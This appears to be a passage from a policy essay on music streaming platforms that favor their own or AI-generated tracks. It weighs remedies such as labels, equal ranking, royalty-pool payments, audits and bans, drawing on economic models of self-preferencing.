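| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
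|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI use and for ownership | Listeners misled by invented artists | Musicians' lost places and income |
| Equal ranking | Places lost to favoritism | Places lost to cheap tracks that listeners like as much |
| Paying house tracks' share into the royalty pool | The service's saving on each play | Most of the displaced musician's loss |
| Outside audits | The lack of evidence | Everything, unless someone can act on the findings |
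| A ban on house content | The conflict of interest | Competition from outsiders' AI tracks |

Labels are the cheapest remedy, and they let listeners decide whether they mind. They would work best on the playlist's cover, for example "30 of these 100 tracks belong to us." To be complete, they would have to cover AI-generated tracks, human-made tracks the platform owns, and tracks it licenses at half price.

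Equal ranking addresses the main complaint, but a platform may respond by raising its commission. *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that uses visibility to limit how many outside sellers compete with its own products. If a regulator bans this, the platform raises its commission to keep some of those sellers out. When the platform has few products of its own, the increase is small, more sellers join and the ban tends to help, but when it has many, the increase can be large enough to leave fewer sellers than before. Equal ranking would therefore work better if regulators required it before a platform's own tracks filled its playlists.

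Hu and colleagues found that a fixed fee for joining would be better for profit and welfare, because sellers would no longer pay to enter a market that never shows their products. For music, a fee of €1 per track would cost the harpist €12 for an album and a spammer €10,000 for ten thousand copies of static. But it would also discourage beginners, whose tracks often earn less than €1.

Paying house tracks' share into the royalty pool would remove the motive for favoring them, rather than police how tracks are ranked. The imaginary service would hand the €7 million to outside rights holders, and for a track licensed at half the usual royalty, it would pay in the other half. It would then save nothing by choosing its own track, so it would have little reason to favor it except to sell an AI tool or strengthen its position in the next royalty negotiation. A video platform could similarly pay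 into a creators' fund what it would have owed for an outsider's video.

The remedy does less for the musicians who lose their places. The ambient musician in the payout example lost €35,000 and got back only about €3,900, because the money went to everyone. A service could instead divide the money among the outside tracks on the same playlist. If house tracks held 30 of 100 places and every track had the same number of plays, each of the other 70 would earn about 43 percent more, but the harpist would still get nothing once she was off the playlist.

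Audits make the other remedies enforceable, because outsiders cannot see the contracts or the ranking software. They are also the only way to test most of the platforms' defenses. A service confident that its tracks deserve their placement has good reason to volunteer for an audit.

Economists disagree about a ban on house content. Hagiu and colleagues found that barring a platform from selling its own products often hurts consumers, mainly because those products hold prices down, which matters less in music. In the model that ESMT Berlin summarizes, a ban is better because it leads to more outside products, lower fees and lower prices. A regulator could instead allow house content and limit the fees that platforms charge outsiders. The nearest equivalent in streaming would be a minimum royalty that also applied to house tracks.

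A ban would also be the hardest remedy to define. A rule against platforms owning tracks would have allowed Spotify's Perfect Fit Content program, which licenses music from production companies. A rule against all cheap licenses would stop musicians from accepting a lower rate to find an audience, and a rule covering video could stop Netflix from making films. On a music service, ranking all tracks by the same rules and requiring payments into the royalty pool would address the favoritism and most of the motive for it, without removing tracks that people like.
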